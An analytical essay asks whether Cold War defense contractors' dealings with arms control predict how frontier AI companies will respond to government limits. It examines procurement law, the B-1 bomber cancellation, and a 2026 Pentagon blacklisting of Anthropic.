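# Where the comparison between defense contractors and AI companies breaks down

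## What the comparison with defense contractors claims

People who fear that AI companies would block an agreement between governments to limit advanced AI often compare them to defense contractors. By a common account, American weapons makers used their money and political connections to obstruct arms control during the Cold War. Those who draw the comparison take this behavior as a guide to what AI companies will do when a government tries to restrict their products.

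Arms control means agreements between states to limit weapons or their testing, production or deployment. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe its purpose as removing or limiting whatever destabilizes the balance between rivals, on the theory that even enemies can gain from avoiding war. Three US-Soviet agreements come up often. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted each side's systems for shooting down incoming missiles. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never approved by the US Senate, capped both countries' long-range missiles and bombers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers.

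A defense contractor is a company that earns most of its income by developing and making weapons and military equipment for a government, which orders and pays for them through procurement. A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. "Limits on AI" means any law or international agreement that restricts how companies build highly capable AI systems, how fast they build them, or how they release them. The term is broader than arms control because it covers domestic law as well as treaties.

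A famous source of the suspicion of contractors is President Dwight Eisenhower's televised farewell address of January 17, 1961. He warned of a "military-industrial complex", the combination of a very large military establishment with a permanent arms industry. In the National Archives transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he describes this combination as new. Before the Second World War the country had no armaments industry, and ordinary manufacturers switched to weapons when a war required it. By 1961 annual military spending exceeded the net income of all American corporations, and Eisenhower said that people felt the combination's influence in every city, statehouse and federal office. He asked his successors to guard against its "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought".

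Eisenhower also called the need for the arms industry imperative, which is why *What Ike Really Said*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, objects to people who use "military-industrial complex" as a term of abuse. The objection is fair, but he also warned of a "disastrous rise of misplaced power." It matters more for arms control that he did not blame the industry when, later in the same speech, he called disarmament "a continuing imperative" and confessed disappointment at how little he had achieved. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025), he was worried about the industry's influence on military procurement and defense policy. The claim that contractors also stopped treaties needs separate evidence.

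### Who compares AI with weapons, and for what purpose

Several people have applied Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the military-industrial complex to AI. President Joe Biden warned of a "tech-industrial complex" days before he left office in January 2025, as Chesterman recounts. Frazier (2024), in *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex*, had already applied Eisenhower's warning to a White House memorandum on AI and national security, which he thought would entrench power in a few companies and steer AI toward military ends. Chatham House (2026) sees a similar danger as commercial AI firms become embedded in defense ministries. The blogger Dubach, in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, compares AI labs with Lockheed, which took about fifty years to become dependent on government orders, and expects the labs to become dependent faster.

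The same comparison can serve nearly the opposite purpose. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how states could reassure one another about powerful AI, addresses its proposals mostly to governments. To the objection that companies are building the technology, it replies that contractors build many American military systems too. On this view, private ownership matters little because the state remains the most important actor. Frazier and Chatham House, by contrast, fear that companies will grow too powerful alongside the state. The two views imply different things about who would win a dispute over limits.

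A larger body of writing behind these remarks compares AI with nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that this analogy has won out over at least fifty others. Some people use it to urge speed. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. In February 2025, US energy secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Others use the analogy to urge restraint, and look for an AI counterpart to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs.

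*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The works deal mainly with what states did to each other and how regulators kept reactors safe, and none of the four areas is resistance by industry.

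Hatz defends the analogy against critics who say the two technologies are too different, because in her reading most authors who use it are not copying a policy. Some borrow concepts. Mutual assured destruction has inspired a proposal under which rival states would deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Others look for warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as a way of preserving US dominance. Others use old proposals to show that governments once took very ambitious ideas seriously. None of these uses requires a close match between the cases, but a prediction about how companies will behave is only as good as the match between the companies.

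Writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually mention private companies, if at all, as a reason for caution. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list private-sector leadership among ten ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons, and report that in 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models while governments built two. Both technologies are dual-use, with civilian and military applications, but Klyman and Piliero note that nuclear fuel for a power station is separable from material for a bomb, whereas the same AI system can help design a medicine or a neurotoxin. Fujimoto and Benz repeat Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that companies competing for primacy may give too little weight to the national interest. Fujimoto and Benz still keep the nuclear precedent, for three reasons: the risks are of comparable size, the record of hostile superpowers building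 trust is unusually long, and AI researchers already know the concepts. These reasons all concern states and strategy, so they don't support a forecast about industry.

Opponents of AI arms control reject the comparison at an earlier point. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call such arms control "a disastrous mistake" in the title of their article. Their publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, has published the argument that AI is a general-purpose capability and that diplomats make a category error when they treat it as a class of weapons to count and cap. If so, an AI treaty might fail regardless of how the companies behaved. Uppsala University (2026) likewise finds that the main resistance to rules on autonomous weapons comes from major powers, the same ones that blocked a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. When a limit fails, the reason may therefore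 be that governments never wanted it rather than that industry stopped it.

Most of the literature does not discuss industry, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) does. It examines whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide they must, and lists the political influence of AI companies among fifteen developments that could take that option away.

### How to test a lesson from history

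The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the form of an argument from analogy. One case (the source) resembles another (the target) in certain known respects. The source has some further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. Here, defense contractors are the source, AI companies are the target, and the further feature is some pattern in how an industry responds to limits.

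Such an argument can't be judged by counting resemblances. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same color as" among swans has the same formal properties as the relation "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one color commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so, because the shared formal properties have no bearing on grouping. Similarly, contractors and AI companies both employ skilled engineers, hire lobbyists and warn about foreign rivals, but even a much longer list of such resemblances would not show whether a government can overrule them.

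The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter standard in 1966. She distinguished the similarities between two cases from the relations among features within each case, and required those relations to be causal. The features that the cases share must help cause the feature that the argument carries from one to the other, and the cases must not be known to differ in any essential part of that cause. Applied to industries, this means that a lesson from one carries over to another only if the mechanism that produced it is also present there.

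The encyclopedia concludes that Hesse's causal condition is probably too restrictive, since a strong correlation can sometimes substitute for a known cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared a dozen properties with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, which was attracted by points. He was right, though he had no causal account linking those properties to the attraction. But Franklin could propose an experiment to test his prediction. The history of arms control offers only a handful of treaties, most of them between the same two states, and as Hatz notes, historians cannot rerun events to see what would have happened otherwise. With so few cases, a correlation is weak evidence, and an analogy has to rely mostly on the causal mechanism.

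Someone could easily misuse the rule by treating the conclusion as false whenever the mechanism is missing. A missing mechanism means only that the old case no longer supports the conclusion, which may still be true for another reason. For example, a government that cannot cut off a company's income might stop the company with a criminal statute.

### Five lessons about industry resistance

Five lessons from the Cold War comparison are specific enough to test in this way. Each combines a claim about what happened to contractors with an often unstated claim about why it happened.

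1. A government can impose limits over an industry's objections because it controls the industry's income. A contractor that loses an order for a missile has few other places to sell it, because it works in a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. The mechanism is financial dependence on the same government that wants the limit. AI companies sell mostly to businesses and consumers, so the test is how much of this dependence exists for them, and whether some other power can replace it.

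2. Company pressure seldom decides a treaty's fate, but it shapes what the government buys alongside the treaty. The proposed explanation lies in who makes each decision. Presidents and senators settle a treaty on grounds of strategy and party, in public view, while the choice of a particular bomber passes through officials and committees that contractors know well. A president who is short of votes may even offer a new weapon to win them. Barnett expects something blunter from AI companies, namely that they will lobby against restraint itself, as they already lobby against regulation. Whether that would succeed depends partly on whether AI policy has a similar division between the decision to set a limit and the decisions about spending.

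3. Resistance grows with the money and jobs already committed. A weapon that exists only on paper has few defenders. Once it has factories and payrolls it has a constituency, a group that gains from a product and will defend it politically. Barnett observes that investors in data centers are already counting on continued progress in AI. He rates company influence as reversible and society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and he thinks each makes the other worse. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reaches the same forecast from the Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar David Collingridge: a technology is easy to control while its harms are still unclear, and hard to control once the economy has absorbed it. Both are predictions, and neither author measures how fast resistance rises with investment.

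4. Companies accept limits when a government offers them other work. This assumes that a contractor cares about orders and about keeping its engineers busy, and much less about which weapon they build. The nearest thing to a substitute in Barnett's plan is permission to keep selling. He would ban training runs (the computing work that builds a model) above a set size, but would let companies continue inference, which means running finished models for users. Much then depends on what the companies want. Barnett himself says that their leaders are selected for believing in the benefits of advanced AI, and such people may not regard sales of the current model as compensation for giving up the next one. Some may also want limits without any compensation, since the heads of rival companies called for restraint in September 2026, according to Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling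 for Restraint*.

5. Companies' claims about security need independent checking because the companies profit from them. A contractor that warns of a gap in the nation's defenses usually has something to sell that would fill it. Critics see the same conflict of interest in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes companies that invoke rivalry with China while asking for lighter rules, and Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, says the arms race now serves to "avert safety and security scrutiny" of military AI. A profit motive does not make a warning false. Eisenhower believed in the Soviet threat and distrusted the influence of the people paid to meet it. The lesson therefore calls for someone with enough expertise to judge the claim and no income riding on the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have themselves proposed that federal agencies acquire the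 ability to assess powerful AI systems quickly, though an agency that relied on the companies for its information would not be much of a check.

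## How a single buyer could end a weapons program

The first of the five lessons depends on the claim that, in the Cold War arms market, the government could end a weapon by no longer paying for it, whatever the contractor thought. This is mostly right as a matter of law but much less reliable as a description of politics. The steps a weapon went through, from the first request to the last payment, show the difference.

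### From a military requirement to a payment

A weapon started as a requirement, a statement by one of the armed services of what a new system had to do. Smith (2022), in *Defence acquisition and procurement*, describes an ideal procedure in which planners start with the likely threats, work out which forces could meet them, and then derive a budget. Real projects tend to start out too optimistic, he explains, because everyone involved gains by underestimating the cost. Politicians want something to announce, officers want the weapon, civil servants have a budget to spend, and companies want the contract. They also hope that once a project is in the plan, it will be hard to remove.

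Congress then had to supply the money, a year at a time, through two laws. An authorization act approved a program and set conditions on it. An appropriations act gave the Defense Department the legal power to commit money. A bomber that took ten years to develop and build therefore came up for decision about ten times, and each time Congress could shrink the order or drop it. Congress could also pay for weapons that the president did not want. Since the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel approved spending has had to ask Congress to withdraw the money. The "single buyer" was therefore two institutions, and a cancellation lasted only if both tolerated it.

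Once money was available, the department signed a contract. While a design was still uncertain, it often agreed to reimburse the contractor's costs and add a fee. For production, it more often agreed to a fixed price. The two sides bargained over price and schedule, but regulations dictated many other terms. One standard clause let the government change the work partway through, and the contractor had to accept the change but received compensation. *Monopsony* (1973), a study commissioned by the contractors' trade body, the Aerospace Industries Association, includes this clause among its grievances.

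On long fixed-price contracts, the government made progress payments that usually covered between 75 and 90 percent of a contractor's costs before delivery.

A weapons program could end at any of these stages. The service could withdraw its requirement, the president could leave the weapon out of his budget, Congress could refuse to fund it, or an official could terminate a signed contract.

### Why contractors had nowhere else to sell

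In an ordinary market, a supplier who dislikes one buyer's terms can sell to another. The Aerospace Industries Association study, drawing on work by Herbert Spiro, explains that a supplier under monopsony has no other buyer. Its opportunity cost, meaning what its plant and staff could earn in their best alternative use, is close to zero, so it will accept a poor price rather than leave the plant idle. It may even sell below cost for a while in the hope of a profitable order later. Spare capacity at rival companies further strengthens the buyer's position.

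Zero opportunity cost is an extreme assumption, but many contractors came close to it. The government bought 94 percent of American aerospace output in 1953 and still bought 78 percent in 1971. The industry's engineers were too specialized and expensive for most civilian products, its factories made small numbers of very costly items, and its sales staff knew only one customer. A company that left the market would have had to break up the teams it needed to re-enter it.

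Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer, whose 1962 study of weapons buying became a classic, doubted that "market" was the right word for it. *Defense Market(s)* (Driessnack, 2025) quotes their complaint that people discussed weapons as if "competition" and "price" had their usual meanings. A government ordering a new missile was paying a company to invent one, rather than choosing among finished products, and nobody yet knew what it would cost or whether it would work. The buyer's greatest power was therefore over whether the product would exist.

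Contractors needed government permission to export arms, so foreign customers were not an independent alternative. Smith points out that the same government is often a contractor's main customer, funds its research and regulates its exports. US control also extends to some weapons made in other countries. Britain needed US approval to sell 72 Typhoon fighters to Saudi Arabia because the aircraft contained US technology. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey, an ally, from the F-35 fighter program for buying a Russian air defense system, which stopped delivery of more than 100 aircraft.

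Washington sometimes opened the foreign market deliberately. Mullins (2025) recounts in *The Myths of the Last Supper* that the Nixon administration expanded foreign military sales partly to support contractors through the budget cuts after Vietnam. Exports could make up for part of a lost American order, but only if the government that had withdrawn the order allowed them. Export control also mattered for arms control, because a government that declined to buy a weapon while its maker sold it abroad would have saved money without limiting the weapon.

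The single buyer was less unified in the early Cold War than the theory suggests. According to *Monopsony, bailouts, and regulations*, an Acquisition Talk blog post that draws on Peck and Scherer, the Navy's bureaus and the Army's technical services had considerable autonomy in the 1940s and 1950s. Two Navy bureaus, for example, competed to build missiles. A company that failed to interest one office could try another, until central planning in the 1960s removed much of that freedom.

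### Contract terms that made stopping cheap

The government could end a contract because doing so was in its interest, without proving that the contractor had done anything wrong. This right is called termination for convenience. The Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government's Convenience* traces it to the end of the Civil War, when the Navy suspended contracts for equipment it no longer needed. One contractor objected that its contract gave the Navy no such power. The Supreme Court sided with the Navy, reasoning that the public service would suffer if officials could not adapt contracts to changed circumstances. Later regulations required agencies to include the right in their procurement contracts.

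Courts interpret the government's interest very broadly. They have accepted terminations made because the agency no longer needed the goods, the work had become too costly, relations with the contractor had deteriorated, or the agency wanted to avoid a dispute with Congress. A contractor can win a claim for breach in unusual cases, such as when the agency never intended to keep its promises. Termination for default is a separate procedure for contractors that fail to perform. If the government wrongly alleges default, courts typically treat the termination as one for convenience, so the government usually owes only the ordinary settlement.

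That settlement is smaller than the damages a private company would normally owe for backing out of a deal, which include the profit the seller expected to make. The current federal rule, *49.202 Profit*, allows a contractor profit on its preparations and the work it has done, but excludes "anticipatory profits". Cold War contractors worked under the same principle, and the Aerospace Industries Association objected in 1973 that it departed from the common law of contracts. Under the rules in *FAR Overhaul*, a rewritten text of the federal purchasing regulations, a contractor that receives a termination notice generally has to stop work at once, place no more orders for it and terminate the related subcontracts. The two sides settle the bill afterward.

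The government also had practical reasons to pay contractors something when it canceled their contracts. The Congressional Research Service observes that if agencies could cancel without compensation, fewer companies would deal with them, and the government might pay more for worse goods.

Two other arrangements reduced what a contractor stood to lose. Through progress payments, it had already recovered most of its spending by the time the notice arrived. The government also often owned the factory. Mullins describes how private companies produced most munitions in government-owned plants during the Second World War. The practice continued for some major weapons. General Dynamics, for example, built fighters in an Air Force plant in Fort Worth, Texas. A company that had borrowed to build such a factory would have needed years of orders to repay the loan.

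A study by Congress's auditors of 74 large contractors from 1966 to 1969, quoted by the Aerospace Industries Association, suggests how much this helped. Before tax, defense work earned 4.3 percent of sales, against 9.9 percent for comparable commercial work, but the returns on stockholders' equity were almost level, at 21.1 and 22.9 percent. These figures imply that a dollar of stockholders' money supported about $4.90 of defense sales but only about $2.30 of commercial sales. Borrowing may explain part of the gap, but government plants and progress payments probably explain a good deal of it. The association and the auditors both preferred to measure profit against all capital, including borrowed money, which gave 11.2 percent for defense and 14 percent for commercial work. On either measure, the profitability of defense work was much closer to that of commercial work than the margins on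 sales suggest.

Suppose a company agrees to build a batch of aircraft for $11 billion, expecting to spend $10 billion and make a $1 billion profit. The government cancels the contract before the company has delivered any aircraft. Closing down the work costs $100 million, on which the company earns no profit.

| Illustrative figures | Stop after $3 billion of work | Stop after $9 billion of work |
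|---|---|---|
| Cost of work done | $3.0 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Profit on that work, at 10 percent | $0.3 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Cost of closing down | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Total the government pays | $3.4 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Saving compared with finishing | $7.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Expected profit the contractor never receives | $0.7 billion | $0.1 billion |

If progress payments have covered 80 percent of costs, the government has already paid $2.4 billion in the early case and owes another $1 billion. A private buyer would also have owed the contractor's $0.7 billion of lost profit. The government has the same legal right to cancel in the late case, but it would save only $1 billion and have no aircraft to show for the other $10 billion. Because canceling saves less as a program goes on, a program that survives its early years becomes safer even if its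 contractor does not lobby Congress.

### Carter, Reagan and the B-1 bomber

The best-known use of this power in the later Cold War concerned the B-1, a bomber the Air Force wanted to replace its aging B-52s. The Air Force planned to buy 244, with Rockwell International as the main contractor. On June 30, 1977, President Jimmy Carter announced that he would not put the B-1 into production. He had concluded that B-52s carrying new cruise missiles, small pilotless jets that fly low to avoid radar, could do the job more cheaply. Congress let the decision stand after a fight over funds it had already approved.

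Rockwell had no legal way to make the government buy bombers, and the government didn't need Rockwell's agreement to pursue the mission another way. Eland argues in *Reforming a Defense Industry Rife with Socialism, Industrial Policy, and Excessive Regulation* that a sole buyer keeps its leverage even over a company with no competitors because few missions depend on one weapon, so the buyer can move its money to a different one. Carter's decision fits this argument. In 1980 Boeing won the competition to build the Air Force's air-launched cruise missile.

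The same fact limits how far the case applies to arms control. Rockwell lost a bomber program, but the industry gained a missile program, and the country kept the ability to strike the Soviet Union from the air. An agreement that also ruled out the replacement would have threatened more companies and probably met more united opposition.

Carter's decision did not last, either. He had ended production but kept paying for research, and the prototypes flew until 1981. In October of that year, President Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would buy 100 of a modified version, the B-1B. Rockwell delivered the last of them in 1988. The revival went through the same process as the cancellation, with a new request from the president, new money from Congress and new contracts. Today's termination rules also allow an agency to reinstate a canceled contract if it still needs the goods and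 the contractor agrees in writing. A decision not to buy is binding only until the next budget, whereas a treaty presents some obstacle to a later president, who has to withdraw from it openly.

### What happened when spending fell

The government's power over the whole industry became clearer after 1985. Procurement budget authority, the amount Congress allowed the Defense Department to commit to equipment, fell from about $97 billion in fiscal year 1985 to about $43 billion in 1997, or by roughly two-thirds after inflation, according to the department's annual budget tables. Contractors had become more exposed to such cuts just beforehand. Mullins cites a government study that found the military share of aircraft production rose from 43 percent in 1977 to 66 percent in 1985, as civilian orders fell and Reagan's buildup replaced them.

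Defense contractors lost most of their equipment orders in twelve years, which shows that they could not veto government decisions. But the collapse of the Soviet Union had removed the main reason for the orders, and the public wanted the savings. The decline is weaker evidence about whether a government could have imposed the same cuts in 1983, while the Soviet threat remained.

Officials found it easier to cut total spending than to cancel particular weapons. According to Mullins, the Reagan administration stretched programs over more years instead of canceling them. Under President George H. W. Bush, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney wanted to eliminate entire programs, but Congress blocked him. The Clinton administration went back to stretching programs and revived some that the Bush administration had tried to end. Many contractors merged during the cuts.

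Stretching and shrinking an order is an expensive compromise, because the company has to spread the cost of design and tooling over fewer units. Smith gives the example of the F-22 fighter, which was originally estimated at $88 billion for 648 aircraft. By 2009 the estimate was $73.7 billion for 184, and the cost per aircraft had risen from about $136 million to about $400 million.

### Whether the buyer could simply stop

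Monopsony describes only the buyer's side of the market. Once a weapon was in production, often only one company could make it. Economists call a market with one buyer and one seller a bilateral monopoly, and neither side can dictate terms. Smith explains that bargaining strength then depends on what each would lose if they failed to agree. The contractor would lose its income, and the government would lose a weapon it might not be able to get elsewhere, since the company holds the designs and much unwritten know-how.

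The Aerospace Industries Association thought true bilateral monopoly was rare. In its example, a government that dislikes the price of a military cargo ship can order another design, pay a second shipyard to build the first one, or send the cargo by air. This argument is convincing for cargo ships but less so for nuclear submarines. Smith reports that a long gap between British submarine orders left the shipbuilders with fewer skills and caused problems with the next class of boat. In such a case, a pause in orders that seems to save money also harms the buyer.

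Evidence on prices suggests that the government has power over its suppliers. According to Smith, Carril and Duggan (2020) found that after the mergers of the 1990s the Pentagon awarded more contracts without competition, yet its costs did not rise significantly because its buying power restrained the merged companies. David Day, a lieutenant quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Does the DOD have monopsony power in defense markets?*, is more skeptical. He argues that foreign threats and domestic politics largely determine how much the Pentagon buys, and that it has to leave suppliers some reason to keep producing. These views are compatible because a buyer can be strong enough to hold down prices but still be unable to stop buying, as it would need to do to limit weapons.

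The government sometimes went further and kept a contractor in business. In a 1969 statement that Acquisition Talk reproduces, Elmer Staats, the head of Congress's audit office, said the buyer of weapons would at times protect a seller from catastrophic loss to preserve the defense industry. Lockheed, then the Pentagon's largest contractor, was losing heavily on the C-5A, a giant military transport aircraft, and the Defense Department came to its aid in 1970. According to Acquisition Talk, that rescue eventually came to well over $1 billion, while the largest previous rescue of a contractor was $5 million.

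Lockheed's second crisis came from a civilian product. Rolls-Royce, which was developing the engine for Lockheed's new airliner, the L-1011 TriStar, went bankrupt in early 1971. That August, Congress agreed to guarantee up to $250 million in bank loans to Lockheed, and the measure passed the Senate by one vote. Lockheed later repaid the banks, and the Treasury lost nothing. The government was not the customer for the airliner and could have left the company to its creditors. Supporters of the guarantee cited both jobs and Lockheed's importance to defense. The narrow vote shows that contractors could not count on such help, but the case suggests that the government also depended on Lockheed.

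James Kurth, a political scientist, thought this dependence also shaped ordinary purchases. In *The Political Economy of Weapons Procurement* (1972), he argued that as one large contract neared its end, the government tended to give the same production line a new one, often for a similar weapon. He called this the follow-on imperative. Lockheed's plant in Georgia, for example, built the C-141 transport and then the C-5A, while its missile division in California moved from the Polaris submarine missile to its successor, Poseidon. If Kurth was right, the government could end a particular weapons program much more easily than it could stop giving work to the company that ran it.

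The sequence of contracts cannot prove Kurth's explanation. The Navy may have chosen Lockheed for Poseidon because Lockheed had already built a good submarine missile. Smith uses Kurth's phrase but gives a different cause. In Smith's account, armed services find it easier to replace a familiar type of weapon than to abandon it, because the old type has a constituency that an untried alternative lacks. Kurth's cause and Smith's would produce much the same list of contracts. Rockwell also fits Kurth's explanation poorly, since it lost the B-1 in 1977 and waited four years for another bomber order, although it had the space shuttle to build in the meantime.

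Later cases reported by Eland are stronger evidence of deliberate support. The Navy was buying only three destroyers a year, too few for real competition, so it divided the orders between two shipyards. When Boeing and Lockheed Martin competed to build the Joint Strike Fighter (later the F-35), officials made clear that the loser would receive enough other work to remain in military aircraft. Eland, then at the libertarian Cato Institute, objected to these arrangements as a waste of public money, but his examples show that the government was reluctant to lose a supplier.

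The contractors' trade group, the Aerospace Industries Association, instead described the government in 1973 as an overbearing customer that played desperate bidders off against one another. The government refused to reimburse normal business expenses, and these disallowed costs rose from 0.4 percent of sales in 1953 to more than 1.7 percent in 1968. A federal board could also take back profits it considered excessive, sometimes years later. In a 1970 poll, 83 percent of executives at large manufacturers had no interest in seeking more defense contracts. The association wanted an independent board to hold the government to the terms a balanced free market would produce. Under those terms, the government would presumably have had to pay contractors for at least some of the profits they lost when it canceled a contract.

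The association's account of why companies could not leave is credible, although it had an interest in making its members look weak and published the complaint less than two years after Congress rescued Lockheed. The returns on equity do not suggest a helpless industry either. After the Second World War, as Mullins notes, the government canceled its contracts quickly and most companies went back to their civilian products. Cold War specialists had no such products. They depended on the government too much to refuse its terms, which helps explain why they fought cancellations so hard and gave them a strong reason to seek help from Congress.

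That help could outlast several administrations. By 2001, the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, was ten years late and $15 billion over its first cost estimate. According to Eland, senior officials under Reagan, Bush and Clinton tried to cancel it, but Congress kept it going. The government does sometimes end a very large program. In 2009 it canceled the Army's Future Combat Systems, a planned network of vehicles, after spending $32 billion. Smith considers such cases quite rare and concludes that weapons projects are easy to begin but "difficult and expensive to stop".

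The first lesson therefore needs a more modest premise than people usually give it. A contractor could not force the government to keep buying, could not export without permission, and could not claim the profits it had hoped for. Stopping a weapon was legally simple but politically hard, because the president and Congress both had to accept the decision and often wanted the supplier to survive. Any later government could also reverse the decision by asking for the weapon again.

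## What happened when the US government stopped buying from an AI company

When President Carter turned down the B-1, Rockwell could not sell the bomber to anyone else. On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but the company still had more than a thousand large corporate customers. The following months are the closest thing so far to a test of the first lesson, that a government can overrule an industry because it controls the industry's income.

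### Who pays the contractors and the AI companies

To a first approximation, a company that loses the government as a customer loses the revenue it earned from the government. Lockheed Martin reported sales of $71.0 billion in 2024, with 73 percent going to the US government, so its exposure was about $52 billion. Even this is too low, because another 26 percent of sales went to foreign customers, and the US government either arranges such sales or has to permit them. The remaining 1 percent went to American commercial customers.

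*Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, says contracts with government agencies brought in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue. The figure comes from a draft prospectus that Reuters saw about three weeks before Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) gives revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025. If the share applies to that year, government contracts brought in less than $46 million (0.01 × $4.6 billion), which is less than a thousandth of Lockheed's government revenue.

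The share probably leaves out some government use of Claude, since defense agencies got it partly through other companies' platforms, and contractors built it into their own products. But most of Anthropic's income clearly comes from outside government. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that businesses supplied about 80 percent of its income. Individual subscribers presumably account for most of the rest.

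OpenAI built its income on consumer subscriptions to ChatGPT, but in August 2026 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told investors that business customers now brought in more, Forlini reports. OpenAI has yet to file a prospectus, so there is no comparable figure for its government sales. The agreement it signed with the Pentagon in June 2025 was capped at $200 million. If the Pentagon had spent the full amount in one year, it would have equaled about 1.5 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion.

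| Company and year | Revenue | US government share | Other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin, 2024 | $71.0 billion | 73 percent | Foreign buyers 26 percent, US commercial buyers 1 percent |
| General Dynamics, 2024 | $47.7 billion | About 70 percent | Foreign governments, buyers of business jets |
| Palantir, 2024 | $2.9 billion | About 42 percent | Businesses, foreign governments |
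| SpaceX, 2025 forecast | $15.5 billion | About 7 percent from NASA, plus military work | Satellite internet subscribers, commercial launches |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $13 billion | No published figure | Consumers and businesses; businesses now pay more |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Under 1 percent | Businesses about 80 percent (2026 estimate) |

Palantir and SpaceX fall between the two groups. Palantir sells data-analysis software and would lose about two-fifths of its revenue if the US government stopped buying from it. For SpaceX, the table uses a June 2025 forecast by its chief executive, Elon Musk. He gave a figure for NASA but not for the armed forces. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that good relations with US agencies were critical to its business, according to Deccan Chronicle.

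SpaceX and the government depend on each other. In June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts. Neither man followed through. SpaceX has since absorbed Musk's AI company, xAI, so at least one developer of advanced models now belongs to a company that could lose a lot of government work. The government had very little power as a customer over Anthropic in 2026, but its power over AI companies could grow if others became part of companies with that much government work, or if it bought much more AI.

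### A dispute over two uses of Claude

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which rests largely on undisputed facts. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it made an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years.

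Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed them to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision. Anthropic had only the contract to rely on, since it could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

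In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

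Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier found to endanger national security, whose products are kept out of certain government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

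Up to this point, apart from the threats, the dispute was an ordinary disagreement over terms. The Pentagon could have ended the agreement and hired someone else, as it had always been able to do when it no longer wanted a weapon. Anthropic would have lost at most $200 million over two years, while its sales were growing by much more than that every month.

### From a canceled contract to a blacklist

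On the afternoon of February 27, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others already relying on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. He said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

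Hegseth's ban on contractors was potentially far more damaging than the loss of federal sales. Defense contractors buy software for accounting, engineering and customer service, and many other large companies do at least some military work. If they had to choose between the Pentagon and Claude, most would presumably give up Claude. The government supplied less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but it was trying to take away a much larger part by using its power over companies that depended on its orders.

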